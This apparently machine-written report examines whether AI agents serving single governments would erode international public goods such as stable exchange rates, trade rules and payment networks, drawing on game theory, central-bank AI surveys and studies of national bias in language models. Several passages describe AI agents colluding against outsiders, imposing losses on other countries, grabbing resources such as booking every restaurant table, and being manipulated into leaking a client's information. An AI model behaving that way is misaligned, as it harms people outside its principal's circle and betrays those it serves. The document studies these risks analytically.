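# AI agents that serve single nations and the erosion of international public goods

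## What are international public goods, and what is an AI agent that serves one nation?

International public goods benefit many countries at once and are hard to withhold from a country that does nothing to maintain them. Stable exchange rates are a standard example. They let a coffee exporter in Kenya and a machine-tool maker in Germany sign contracts a year ahead without fearing that a currency swing will wipe out the profit, whether or not their own governments did anything to keep currencies steady. Open trade rules and cross-border payment systems also bring wide benefits. All three last only if governments pass up some short-run gains, such as those from a cheaper currency or a new tariff. Until now, human officials have made those choices. AI agents that each work for a single government could come to make some of them, and these shared arrangements might then erode faster or hold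 up better.

### Public goods and their neighbours

Economists use two tests to sort goods into four types. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can stop non-payers from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits the first test to Paul Samuelson (1954) and the second to Richard Musgrave (1959).

| Type | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Example |
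|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A bag of rice |
| Common-pool resource | Yes | No | Fish in the open sea |
| Club good | No | Yes | A film in a cinema |
| Public good | No | No | National defence |

Public goods tend to go unfunded, and an example from the encyclopedia entry shows why. Two people each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to build. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does (100 beats 25, and zero beats a loss of 50), so nobody builds the station, even though both would be better off splitting the cost. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

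Changes in technology and law can move a good from one type to another. Radio broadcasts were once open to anyone with a receiver, but digital encryption has since made them excludable. *Defining International Public Goods* places goods on a spectrum from local to global and uses "international" for those whose benefits extend well beyond national borders but don't necessarily reach everywhere.

Exchange-rate stability is close to a pure international public good. In *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, the economic historian Eichengreen (1987) treats monetary stability as an international public good. He expects the world to get too little of it because governments have to voluntarily give up policies that shift losses onto foreigners. He therefore finds it puzzling that stable monetary systems have existed at all, and have sometimes lasted for decades.

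Trade rules are partly excludable. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, tariff cuts benefited only members, and some later codes benefited only the governments that signed them. Yet countries outside the treaty still benefit when tariffs rarely rise suddenly. Philosophers and economists call a good that is only partly excludable a partial public good. They usually illustrate it with a parade, which people can watch for free from windows along the route but must pay to watch from the stands.

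Payment networks are club goods, since the operator can disconnect a bank or a whole country. Unlike a cinema, a payment network becomes more useful to existing members with each new member, because they gain one more party they can pay. The ready funds that banks need to settle payments also form a small commons within the club. A bank that waits for incoming money before it sends its own is relying on the other banks' funds.

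These differences matter because each kind of institution wears down in its own way.

- **Overuse** drains whatever is rivalrous, such as settlement funds or a pool of emergency credit.
- **Violation** is the typical threat to trade rules. One illegal tariff may do little direct harm, but it weakens everyone else's reason to comply.
- **Exit** threatens payment networks. Each departure lowers the value of staying, which can prompt the next departure.
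- **Neglect** threatens monetary stability. Nobody breaks a rule; nobody pays for upkeep either.

A government could therefore instruct its AI agent to obey every treaty, and the agent could still damage a shared institution, because some kinds of damage don't involve breaking a rule.

### Upkeep without a world government

Within a country, the state can solve the radio-station problem by taxing both people, but no one can tax countries. The economist Charles Kindleberger named this difficulty in the title of *International Public Good without International Government* (1986). He concluded from the Great Depression that a single leading country has to carry the cost. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, quotes him as writing, "For the world economy to be stabilized, there has to be one stabilizer."

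Kindleberger had set out what such a country supplies in an earlier book, *The World in Depression*. Rey (2025), in *Prepare For The Global Euro*, gives the list as he applied it to nineteenth-century Britain:

1. an open market for "distress goods", the products that other countries must sell cheaply in a slump;
2. lending abroad that rises when other lending dries up;
3. coordination of exchange rates and economic policies;
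4. a lender of last resort, which provides cash in a panic when no one else will.

The leader pays for most of this, but in 1931 no country would do so. According to *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988), a banking collapse that started in Austria spread to Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States, with no international lender of last resort to stop it. The new Bank for International Settlements tried to organise a rescue but was too small. The Bank of England said Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The United States and France had the means but did not yet see this as their responsibility. Kindleberger did not think later institutions had closed the gap. The International Monetary Fund took too long to decide, since a lender of last resort may have to act within hours. Central banks could lend one another currency quickly, but that arrangement faltered whenever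 a leading central bank held back.

AI agents might shorten the delay, since software could assess a request for emergency credit in minutes. But they would not address the holding back if they were instructed to put one country first.

Some people dispute that stability needs a dominant country. Eichengreen tested the idea with a simple game between two countries on fixed exchange rates. A country that devalues by an amount Δe takes output worth αΔe from the other, where α measures how strongly output responds to the exchange rate. Each devaluation also damages monetary stability at a total cost c, of which a country with a share s of world output bears sc. The other country can retaliate with an equal devaluation, which wins back its lost output and imposes the cost c again.

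Suppose αΔe is 60 and c is 100. If the two countries are the same size, the first to devalue gains 60 and bears 50. But the other country will retaliate, because it would win back 60 and bear only another 50. The first country would then have no gain and a loss of 100. It expects this, so it doesn't devalue. Now suppose one country has 20% of world output and the other has 80%. The small country gains 60 and bears 20 if it devalues. The large one could win back 60 by retaliating, but would bear another 80, so it doesn't retaliate, and the small country devalues.

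In this model, a dominant country behaves well but fails to discipline others, and a system of similarly sized countries is more stable. Eichengreen reads the history as more mixed. He says a dominant power sometimes helped, but negotiation between governments was central even then. The political scientist Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, likewise argues that countries can cooperate without a dominant power, though with difficulty, and that international regimes (agreed rules and the bodies that run them) make cooperation easier.

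The equal-sized countries in the game hold back out of pure self-interest, because they foresee retaliation. A selfish AI agent with good foresight might therefore leave a public good intact.

How much this matters depends partly on whether a leading country still supplies global public goods. Rey, an economist at London Business School, argued in May 2025 that the United States was ceasing to supply them and that no successor was ready. As evidence of fading trust in the dollar, she pointed to the weeks after the American tariff announcements of April 2025, when US government bond yields rose while shares and the dollar fell, a pattern more typical of emerging economies. Her article is an opinion column, and a few weeks of market prices are not enough to prove her claim. If she is right, though, maintaining these goods will depend more on bargains among self-interested governments, and therefore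 on the people or AI agents that negotiate them.

### The parts of a state-aligned optimizer

In this report, a *state-aligned optimizer* is an AI agent that searches for the actions that best serve one state's objective and gives weight to other states only as means to that objective. It would probably be an LLM agent, a large language model with goals, memory and tools that let it act over many steps. The definition does not assume that any government runs such a system today. A hypothetical agent working for a finance ministry would have four parts.

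The agent's *objective* might be to raise export earnings over two years while keeping inflation under 3%. This objective leaves out a neighbour's lost sales. The time limit matters as much as that omission, because an agent with a twenty-year objective would have more reason to protect a trading system that its own country will still need.

Its *information* might include trade statistics, market prices and foreign governments' statements. Although the agent gives other states no weight, it still needs a good model of how they will react, for the same reason that a chess player studies an opponent.

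The agent's *permitted actions* could be limited to drafting advice for a minister, or could include buying and selling currency up to a set amount. A treaty can also restrict them, as a list of forbidden actions.

Its *feedback* is whatever the ministry measures afterwards, presumably exports and domestic prices. Harm abroad would affect those measurements only if it led to retaliation or weaker demand.

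This case is deliberately extreme. Real governments care about allies and reputation, and would probably write some of that concern into the instructions. The extreme case is useful because it isolates the effects of national self-interest.

### Why obedience is not enough

If the agent does exactly what the ministry intends, much of the writing on AI alignment would count that as success. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call this *direct alignment*, meaning that the system pursues its operator's goals regardless of how it affects other people. Under *social alignment*, the system's goals must also fit those of the wider society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

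They distinguish direct from social alignment with the example of a social network whose owner builds a recommendation system to maximise user engagement. The system also increases political polarization. If the owner is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because the system did something he did not want. If he does not mind and keeps using it, the system is serving him well, and the failure is one of social alignment. A finance ministry that is content to see its neighbours lose is like the owner who does not mind. Making its agent more obedient would only make the agent more efficient at imposing those losses.

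Social alignment also depends on how large a society is meant. Korinek and Balwit distinguish groups, countries and the whole world, and say that aligning AI with a country is "not necessarily sufficient" because countries compete. Alignment with the whole world is harder to specify, since larger groups agree on less. They suggest that an AI system can at least respect the choices nearly everyone agrees on and leave the rest open.

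Their treatment of competition helps define what should count as damage. When one company wins customers from another, the loser suffers, but society accepts this as long as both follow the rules and consumers benefit. Similarly, a country that takes export sales from its neighbour by making better cars harms no institution, but it does if it takes those sales by breaking a tariff commitment.

Korinek and Balwit also observe that informal norms reach governments only through the people who work in them. An official may refuse to treat a foreign counterpart shabbily, or at least delay doing so. If an agent replaces the official, that restraint is lost unless someone builds it into the agent. They favour imposing norms directly on AI systems as well as on their operators, partly to cover cases where the operator does not comply.

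### How groups of agents fail

The discussion so far has covered one agent. Many agents create new problems, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts into three failure modes.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but still fail to reach it. In a driving simulation, Hammond and colleagues paired a language model trained to pull right for an emergency vehicle, the American convention, with one trained to pull left, an Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now long outdated, but the failures came more from clashing conventions than from weak reasoning. National agents that all wanted calm currency markets could fail in a similar way if each followed its own central bank's habits.

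*Conflict* covers agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. Examples include wars, an exhausted fishery, and a regulatory race to the bottom. Most of the erosion described above is conflict in this sense.

*Collusion* is cooperation that outsiders have reason to oppose. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The agents of a few large economies might similarly settle into tariffs that suit those economies at the expense of smaller countries. This would look peaceful, so an absence of trade wars is weak evidence that trade rules are working well.

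Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems become more capable, while conflict and collusion may get worse. One reason is that inconvenience limits much selfish behaviour. Their example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest, which few people would bother to do by telephone. Trade policy may offer many similar opportunities that officials have not pursued because finding them took too much work. But Hammond and colleagues also note that AI could search for settlements that human negotiators miss, monitor agreements and act as a mediator.

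### The claim to test

The claim is about what happens when several governments let AI agents that serve their own nations make decisions about exchange rates, tariffs or payments, while national goals, treaties and penalties stay the same. It holds that shared institutions would then lose stability, compliance, members or funding faster than they would under human officials. The comparison with officials is essential because governments devalued their currencies and raised tariffs against one another long before AI existed, so damage alone would not show that the agents were responsible.

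Several findings would count against the claim. Studies might show that agents with selfish goals sustain a shared resource for as long as people do in the same setting, or that they anticipate retaliation better than officials and hold back more often. People given the same narrow instructions might do just as much harm, which would mean the instructions were at fault. Agents might also fix problems that officials neglect, for example by arranging emergency credit in time. No known study tests the whole claim. The available evidence comes from economic theory, the history of devaluations and tariffs, crashes in automated markets, and simulations. None of it involves AI agents running the economic policy of real states.

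## How much economic policy have states already handed to AI?

As far as anyone outside government can tell, states have handed very little economic policy to AI. Many central banks and some ministries now use AI in their economic work, mostly for reading, drafting and forecasting. But as of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an AI agent setting an exchange rate, a tariff or a rule for cross-border payments on its own authority.

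Four steps of delegation help to sort the cases:

1. Analysis: the system collects or summarises information, and an official works out what to do.
2. Recommendation: the system proposes a specific action, such as selling a bond.
3. Action with approval: the system prepares the action and carries it out once an official agrees.
4. Action without approval: the system acts, and officials monitor it.

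An agent that serves one nation could do harm at any step, since a minister can follow bad advice. An official has a chance to object at the first three steps, but at the fourth the damage may come before anyone objects.

### The documented cases

Central banks have published the most figures, mostly about how they manage their reserves, the foreign currency and bonds a country holds partly to defend its own currency. In November 2025, 61% of central banks said AI was not meaningfully supporting their operations, according to *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) by OMFIF, a London research forum for public investors. NDTV reported in *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* (2025) that central banks kept AI away from consequential decisions, partly because they feared that AI-driven behaviour could "accelerate future crises".

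OMFIF's next survey, *Investing amid shifting tides* (2026), covered 90 official institutions. It found that 66% of reserve managers planned to use more AI, but only 9% were satisfied with their current use. Among central banks, 89% in developed economies used AI, compared with 44% in emerging markets. If AI does help countries gain at their neighbours' expense, richer countries will probably get that help first. But "use" can mean an economist asking a chatbot to summarise a report, so these percentages are weak evidence of how much policy states have delegated to AI.

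Central banks' plans for AI are ahead of their use of it. Half of 44 central banks called AI a key goal of their 2026 plans, up from 30.8% a year earlier, according to Central Banking's *AI surges as focus for strategic planning*. Some economics departments reported that AI had a "major impact" on their work, for the first time since the question appeared in 2023, according to Central Banking's *AI impact and usage growing in central bank economics departments*. Reserve managers expect only a moderate effect over the next year, rating it an average of three on a five-point scale in Central Banking's *Managers predict moderate AI impact on reserves*.

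Officials at Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign wealth fund, told Reuters in March 2026 that AI agents would eventually make some limited decisions while people monitored them, but not yet, because the tools still made errors. About half of the fund's 700 employees already write their own tools with Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, according to the story in the Cyprus Mail. They use these tools to check 7,000 companies for risks, prepare for meetings and simulate contract negotiations. The fund also uses AI to analyse when to trade, which its chief executive described as an exception to its policy of not automating investment decisions. He did not say whether a trader approves each order.

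The United Arab Emirates comes closest to having an AI system with a national economic objective. In January 2026 its trade ministry signed an agreement with Presight, an Abu Dhabi company, for a platform that would analyse customs records, shipping routes and trade agreements in real time. The aims include more foreign trade and a stronger position in trade negotiations, and the ministry wants to become the world's first "fully AI-driven" trade ministry, according to The National's *UAE to launch AI-driven foreign trade platform in boost to global impact*. However, the planned functions include only analysis for policymakers and services for businesses, such as smart certificates of origin, and the platform was not yet operating when the ministry announced it.

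The MIT professor Alex Pentland wrote in Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* (2026) that most smaller countries are looking for "sovereign" AI agents for trade, banking and government services. His article is an opinion piece and doesn't describe any such agent in use.

The best-documented AI tools for diplomacy are research prototypes. MOVE 37, a project at Harvard's Belfer Center, is developing research agents, live translation, dashboards that track each party's position, and "sandboxes" for trying out strategies. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports that speakers at the project's launch in February 2026 agreed that people must keep authority over negotiations, but were less united on what the tools are for. The project's director, Michael McQuade, expected them to provide competitive leverage, while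 Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, did not want tools built to "beat the person in front of me".

| Case | What the AI does | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Central banks' reserve management | Support work, away from consequential decisions | Analysis |
| Norway's fund, research tools | Monitors companies, prepares staff for meetings | Analysis |
| Norway's fund, trading | Analyses when to trade | At least recommendation |
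| Norway's fund, future agents | Limited decisions under monitoring | Action without approval (planned, no date) |
| UAE trade platform | Analyses trade data, supports negotiators | Analysis (planned) |
| MOVE 37 | Tracks positions, generates strategic options | Analysis and recommendation (prototypes) |

The line between the third and fourth steps is less firm than it looks in the table. Robyn Scott, who runs a training company for public servants, warned at the same launch about officials "sleeping at the wheel", because people stop checking a system once it is usually right. A ministry whose staff approve every proposal within seconds has in practice delegated the decision, whatever its procedures require.

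### What a policy optimizer looks like

Research on monetary policy gives a more exact picture of how an agent could pursue a national objective. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, trained a program to set American interest rates. Its task was to keep a standard measure of failure, the loss, as small as possible:

L = w₁(π − π*)² + w₂y²

Here π is inflation and π* is the target, 2%. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which national output is above or below what the economy can sustain. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much missing each target matters, and Hinterlang and Tänzer set both to 0.5. The formula squares each miss, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same size. If inflation is 3% and output is 2% below its sustainable level, the loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5.

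They first used quarterly US data from 1987 to 2007 to estimate how inflation and output respond to interest rates, once with linear equations and once with small neural networks, which can capture nonlinear relationships. The agent then acted as the central bank in the resulting simulated economy. Each quarter it observed inflation and the output gap, chose an interest rate of zero or more, and received a reward equal to the loss with the sign reversed, plus an extra penalty for large misses. It trained for 500 runs of up to 50 quarters each. The agent never saw the equations, so it had to learn by trial and error which interest rates kept later losses small.

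Hinterlang and Tänzer then replayed the two decades under different policies:

| Policy | Average loss, linear economy | Average loss, neural-network economy |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve's actual record | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Best of three simple rules | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Best linear learned policy | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Best nonlinear learned policy | – | 1.04 |

The Taylor rule, a common benchmark, raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation and by half a point for each point of output gap. In the neural-network economy, the linear learned policies cut the loss by over 35% and the nonlinear ones by over 43% compared with the Federal Reserve's actual decisions. Compared with the best simple rule, the best linear policy cut the loss by about 9% and the best nonlinear one by about 19%. In the linear economy, the best learned policy improved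 on the Federal Reserve's record by only about 6%.

Even the smaller gains may overstate the agent's performance, because it was trained and scored on the same estimated economy. In the neural-network version of that economy, higher interest rates oddly raise inflation when output is below its sustainable level. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that this may reflect the particular history of the 1990s. The replay also assumes that households and firms would not change their behaviour under a new policy. To check whether this matters, Hinterlang and Tänzer tested their linear policies in 11 standard economic models, most of which let people anticipate policy. The linear policies were generally more stabilising than the common rules.

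The loss function includes no foreign variables, and neither the agent's observations nor the two estimated equations include an exchange rate, a trading partner or another central bank. The agent therefore could not learn about retaliation, which restrains the equal-sized countries in Eichengreen's devaluation game. One of the 11 models, from the International Monetary Fund, links several economies, but the comparison still scored each policy on a single set of figures for inflation, output and interest rates.

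This omission comes from the Federal Reserve's mandate, which Hinterlang and Tänzer used as the agent's objective, and not from reinforcement learning. A human committee that followed the mandate strictly would ignore foreigners too. Committee members may still worry about foreign economies, whereas an agent would need an explicit instruction to take them into account. It would be easy to add a third term to the objective, such as w₃ times the square of a neighbour's output gap. Choosing w₃ is harder, because it means deciding how much domestic inflation or unemployment to accept for another country's sake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a policy agent by Khundadze and Semmler that covers a euro area of two blocs, so wider objectives are at least technically possible.

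None of this work involves a central bank running such an agent, and much of it does not put the program in charge of policy. The Bank of England staff paper *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the learning agent to represent a household that responds to policy. The agent learned slowly. Unless the researchers stopped the training early, it could also drift away from a good solution after finding one, which would be a serious fault in a program that set interest rates.

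### Whose side does a language model take?

A ministry that wanted an agent today would probably start from a commercial language model rather than train its own, and that model may come from another country. Norway's fund relies on an American one. A model with a built-in preference for its country of origin would serve other countries poorly.

The evidence for such a preference is mixed. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested seven small American, French and Chinese models on which of two countries had acted more justifiably in disputes such as border clashes and trade coercion. It compared each model before and after post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Six of the seven moved towards the side associated with their developer. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved furthest, from roughly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in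 China's favour, but it was the only Chinese model to end up clearly pro-China. Six out of seven could easily be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also counts the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032.

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Chinese models scored between 1 and 5 out of 10 on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 10. The Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese, which the paper interprets as a sign of deliberate tuning for foreign readers. But for two of the three models it names, the difference between languages is a single question, which is too little to establish intent.

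Broader tests suggest that models do not simply favor their home countries. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate two proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyberattacks, and changed only which government supported them.

| Model | US support | EU support | Chinese support | Russian support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
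| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, asked to give reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

The first four rows look like bias toward the developer's side, or at least Western suspicion. In the last row, however, DeepSeek, a Chinese model, also marked down the Chinese-backed proposals when it had to justify its score. A Chinese trade official who asked it for a reasoned assessment might receive one tilted against Beijing's own plan. Chupilkin ran each combination only ten times, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

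In *PowerBench*, the largest of these tests, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) found no sign that a model's treatment of the United States depended on where its developer was based. They sent 24 models, half American and half Chinese, requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. The odds of refusing to help with a power grab were about 16% lower when the United States was the target than when it was the beneficiary. The effect is small, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points in the pooled comparison of the American and Chinese sides.

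*PowerBench* also found that the models refused 14% of requests to take power from an individual but 41% of requests to take it from a society. Commercial models may therefore resist some openly predatory instructions to pursue beggar-thy-neighbour policies, which help one country mainly by shifting a loss onto others. But a finance ministry is unlikely to word its request that way, and the models might not resist a request to "improve export competitiveness".

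For a state-aligned optimizer, it matters more whether a model will faithfully serve the country it is told to serve. Tests suggest that a simple instruction is not enough to ensure this. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) had four models vote on 66 failed UN Security Council resolutions as the representative of a given permanent member, then compared their answers with the real votes. The models made Western members more supportive of the resolutions than they had been. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), ten Chinese and ten American models all answered questionnaires about values more like Americans than like Chinese people, and giving them a Chinese persona changed this only slightly.

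Those tests measure whether a model can represent a country, but not whether it can protect that country's interests against an opponent. *Loyal Agents* (2026) studies the second problem, though with private parties instead of states. It finds that neither general capability nor existing alignment training reliably stops an agent from leaking its client's information or being manipulated by the other side. Additional training against adversaries reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges. A government that can afford to train its own agent could presumably make it much more loyal than an off-the-shelf model, so the disloyalty of current agents gives other countries little lasting protection.

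### What governments do not disclose

All of these tests used models that researchers could obtain and instructions that the researchers wrote, so a ministry's private system could behave quite differently. Surveys cover the institutions themselves, but the published averages do not show which decisions AI influenced.

Freedom-of-information laws reveal less about governments' use of AI than one might hope. In December 2025 someone asked New Zealand's foreign and trade ministry for a list of all its AI systems and the results of any trials. The ministry referred the requester to its website for published documents and limited the other information to one month, because its systems keep search data for only 30 days (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2026). New Zealand's government is unusually open, and many others would not have to answer at all.

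Secrecy is also normal in the areas where delegation would matter most. Negotiators do not reveal how they chose their opening offer, and a central bank has good reason not to warn the market that it is about to buy its own currency. Some governments publish the size of their interventions afterwards, but the totals would look the same whether a trader or an AI agent had chosen the timing.

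## When does each country's self-interest damage what all countries share?

Outsiders may never learn whether a person or an AI agent chose a policy, but they can work out what a purely self-interested choice would be and what would happen if every country made one. Economists have done this for monetary policy and exchange rates since the 1970s. They have found that selfish policies often hurt foreigners without making the world as a whole poorer. Such policies leave every country worse off only under certain conditions, so it matters a great deal whether AI agents would make those conditions more common.

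### Hamada's game between central banks

Hamada (1976), in *A Strategic Analysis of Monetary Interdependence*, treated central banks as players in a game. Turnovsky, Basar and d'Orey call it the seminal work on the subject. In the model, countries keep their exchange rates fixed, and each has goals for inflation and for its balance of payments, roughly the net flow of money into the country. A central bank that creates credit more slowly than its neighbours builds up its reserves by drawing money from them. If every central bank tightens credit to gain reserves from the others, their efforts largely cancel out, and money ends up tighter everywhere than anyone wanted. Hamada had already reached this result in 1974, according to *The Economics of International Policy Coordination*, a 1987 Reserve Bank of Australia paper.

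The Australian paper also considers a case with floating exchange rates, in which two identical countries start with prices that are somewhat too high. If one country raises its interest rate, its currency rises and its imports become cheaper, so it passes some of its inflation to the other country. The other country can do the same, and each chooses the policy that is best for itself, taking the other's policy as given.

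A country's *reaction function* lists its best reply to each policy the other country might choose. Where the two functions meet, neither country can gain by changing its own policy alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. In this case both countries have tightened by the same amount, so neither currency has risen and neither country's imports are cheaper. The only results are lower output and higher interest rates. A planner who set policy for both would have known that two currencies cannot both rise against each other, and would have kept output on target.

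Self-interest can also make monetary policy too loose. The Australian paper cites a model by Canzoneri and Gray in which governments worry more about unemployment than about short-run inflation, so they try to export unemployment by pushing their currencies down.

Cooperation does not always help. In an argument the paper takes from the economist Kenneth Rogoff, workers settle their wages before the central bank sets policy. The bank then has a reason to create surprise inflation, which makes labour cheaper and raises output, but fear of a falling currency restrains it. If two central banks act together, neither currency falls against the other, so that restraint disappears. Workers expect this and demand higher wages, which leaves inflation higher and output lower than without cooperation. An agreement between national AI agents could likewise harm people who had no part in it.

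### An example with four countries

A small example with invented numbers shows how big the gap between selfish and cooperative outcomes can be. Each of four countries chooses a depreciation d of zero or more, and country i receives

a(dᵢ − average of the other three) − (c/2)D²

where D is the total depreciation of all four. The first term is a competitive gain: a country sells more if its currency has fallen further than the others'. The second term is damage to monetary stability, which hits all four countries equally and grows with the square of the total. Let a = 2 and c = 0.5. These values are illustrative and do not come from data.

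Suppose only one country depreciates. Its net gain is 2D − 0.25D². Each extra unit brings it 2 and adds 0.5D to the damage it suffers, so it stops at D = 4, where the two are equal and its net gain is 8 − 4 = 4. The other three countries lose about 6.7 each, 4 from damage to stability and the rest from lost competitiveness.

When all four countries act, each compares the same extra gain of 2 with the same extra damage of 0.5D, so total depreciation again reaches 4. If they split it equally, each depreciates by 1, the competitive gains cancel, and every country loses 4 from the damage. If no country depreciated, each would have 0, but this outcome is unstable because the first unit of depreciation brings a country a gain of 2 and only 0.25 in damage.

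The equal split is one of many equilibria. Once the total stands at 4, no country wants to add to it, however the 4 is divided, so a country that moves first can take all of it. A victim that retaliated with one more unit would win back 2 but suffer 2.25 in extra damage, because each further depreciation does more damage than the last. In Eichengreen's two-country game, by contrast, fear of retaliation restrained countries of equal size. Hamada's paper also covered games with a leader. If real damage grows in this way, speed is a large advantage, and AI agents would presumably be faster than a committee of officials.

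### When selfish policies waste nothing

The example assumes that depreciation damages something shared. If there were no such damage (c = 0), whatever one country gained the others would lose, so the four together would be no poorer. They would still have conflicting interests, but no agreement could make all of them better off.

Korinek (2017), in *Currency wars or efficient spillovers?*, turns this observation into a general objection to the idea that selfish national policies call for cooperation. A spillover is an effect of one country's policy on other countries. Suppose a country saves so much more that the world interest rate falls. Borrowers abroad gain and lenders abroad lose. The lenders may complain, but the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one party better off without making another worse off.

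Korinek's proof adapts the standard theorem that trade between people in competitive markets is efficient under ideal conditions. Korinek replaces the people with governments, each of which buys and sells on the world market on behalf of its citizens. If three conditions hold, the result is efficient even if governments don't coordinate and markets inside each country work badly.

The first condition is that governments act as price-takers, meaning they do not try to move world prices in their own favour. A large importer can push down the price of what it buys by buying less. The importer gains, but the rest of the world loses more, because some trades that would have benefited both sides no longer happen. The temptation to do this grows with the country's size, how much it trades, and how strongly prices respond. A small country meets the condition automatically, while a large one can meet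 it through a treaty or a law that requires its central bank to consider only the domestic economy. Korinek calls this deliberate disregard for world prices "benign neglect".

Governments must also have enough policy instruments to control their country's trade and capital flows, and using them must cost nothing. Suppose sudden inflows of foreign money destabilise a country that has no way to limit them. The lending countries could limit the outflow instead, but have no selfish reason to do so. If both sides have controls and the cost of using them rises with the square of their strength, sharing the job equally halves the total cost. Costly instruments can also lead to pure waste. In one of Korinek's examples, identical countries all impose the same controls to fix the same domestic problem. The controls cancel out, so trade is the same as it would have been without them, but every country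 still bears their cost. The equal split in the four-country example has the same structure.

The third condition is that international markets have no imperfections of their own, such as prices that cannot adjust or harms that have no price. Pollution is the simplest case. A government that cares only about its own citizens, who make up a tenth of the world's population, will count only a tenth of the harm from its factories. No single government can repair a world market, so even wise governments need to cooperate to solve this problem. Korinek's other examples include the overuse of antimicrobials, nuclear proliferation and "the development of a general AI that endangers humanity". But some imperfections give no reason to cooperate. If countries cannot trade a certain good at all, governments face the same limit whether they act together or alone. The damage term in the four-country example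 is a harm without a price, so the example violates the third condition.

Efficient and inefficient policies can therefore look alike. Korinek describes emerging economies that each raise barriers against an inflow of foreign capital. Each barrier diverts money to the other economies, which raise theirs in turn. If the three conditions hold, the world economy is just settling into a new and efficient balance, even though this looks like an arms race. It is just as easy to mistake an inefficient policy for an efficient one. A government that exploits its market power can always describe its policy as a cure for some domestic problem, and the effects abroad would be the same.

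Korinek offers the theorem as a way to find out what has gone wrong, and does not suggest that the real world fully meets its conditions. The theorem has two limits that matter for public goods. First, it is about waste, not fairness, so an efficient result can still be terrible for some countries. Second, it takes the world market and its rules as given. The model therefore omits how a country that loses badly from an "efficient" spillover might respond, such as by quitting a payment system or breaking a trade agreement. This makes Korinek's argument strong against the claim that every spillover is a failure of cooperation, but weaker against the claim that repeated spillovers wear institutions down.

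### How large is the loss?

Even where selfish policy is wasteful, the waste might be too small to matter. The best-known case for this view is Obstfeld and Rogoff's *Global Implications of Self-Oriented National Monetary Rules* (2002). Their model has two identical countries in which workers set wages before they know how productive the economy will be. Each central bank commits in advance to a rule for changing the money supply when productivity changes. Obstfeld and Rogoff compared the rules each country would choose for itself with the rules the two would choose together.

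The selfish and cooperative rules are identical when shocks hit both countries equally, as an oil crisis might, or when people's aversion to risk has one particular value. A central bank's main task in the model is to undo the harm from wages that cannot adjust in time. Once both central banks have done this completely, neither country gains from a small change in policy, so neither has a reason to depart from the common solution.

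For other cases, Obstfeld and Rogoff calculated the gain from stabilising the economy at all, compared with holding the money supply constant, and the further gain from full coordination. They expressed both as percentages of national output.

| Risk aversion | Gain from stabilising | Further gain from coordinating | Second gain as share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.11% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
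| 1 | 1.01% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33% | 0.006% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 0.11% | 0.009% | 8% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.006% | 18% |

The gain from coordinating is never more than a few hundredths of a percent of output. Even that overstates the damage from selfish policy, because the selfish rules are closer to the cooperative ones than the simple stabilising policy is.

An earlier study by Oudiz and Sachs had also found small gains from coordination, but there the gains were small because the United States, Europe and Japan did not trade much with one another in 1984 relative to their size. Coordination could still become more valuable as trade grew. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2002) noted the irony that, if Obstfeld and Rogoff are right, closer economic ties may not require closer coordination. In Obstfeld and Rogoff's model, the gains are small when countries barely trade or when their markets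 are fully integrated, and peak somewhere in between.

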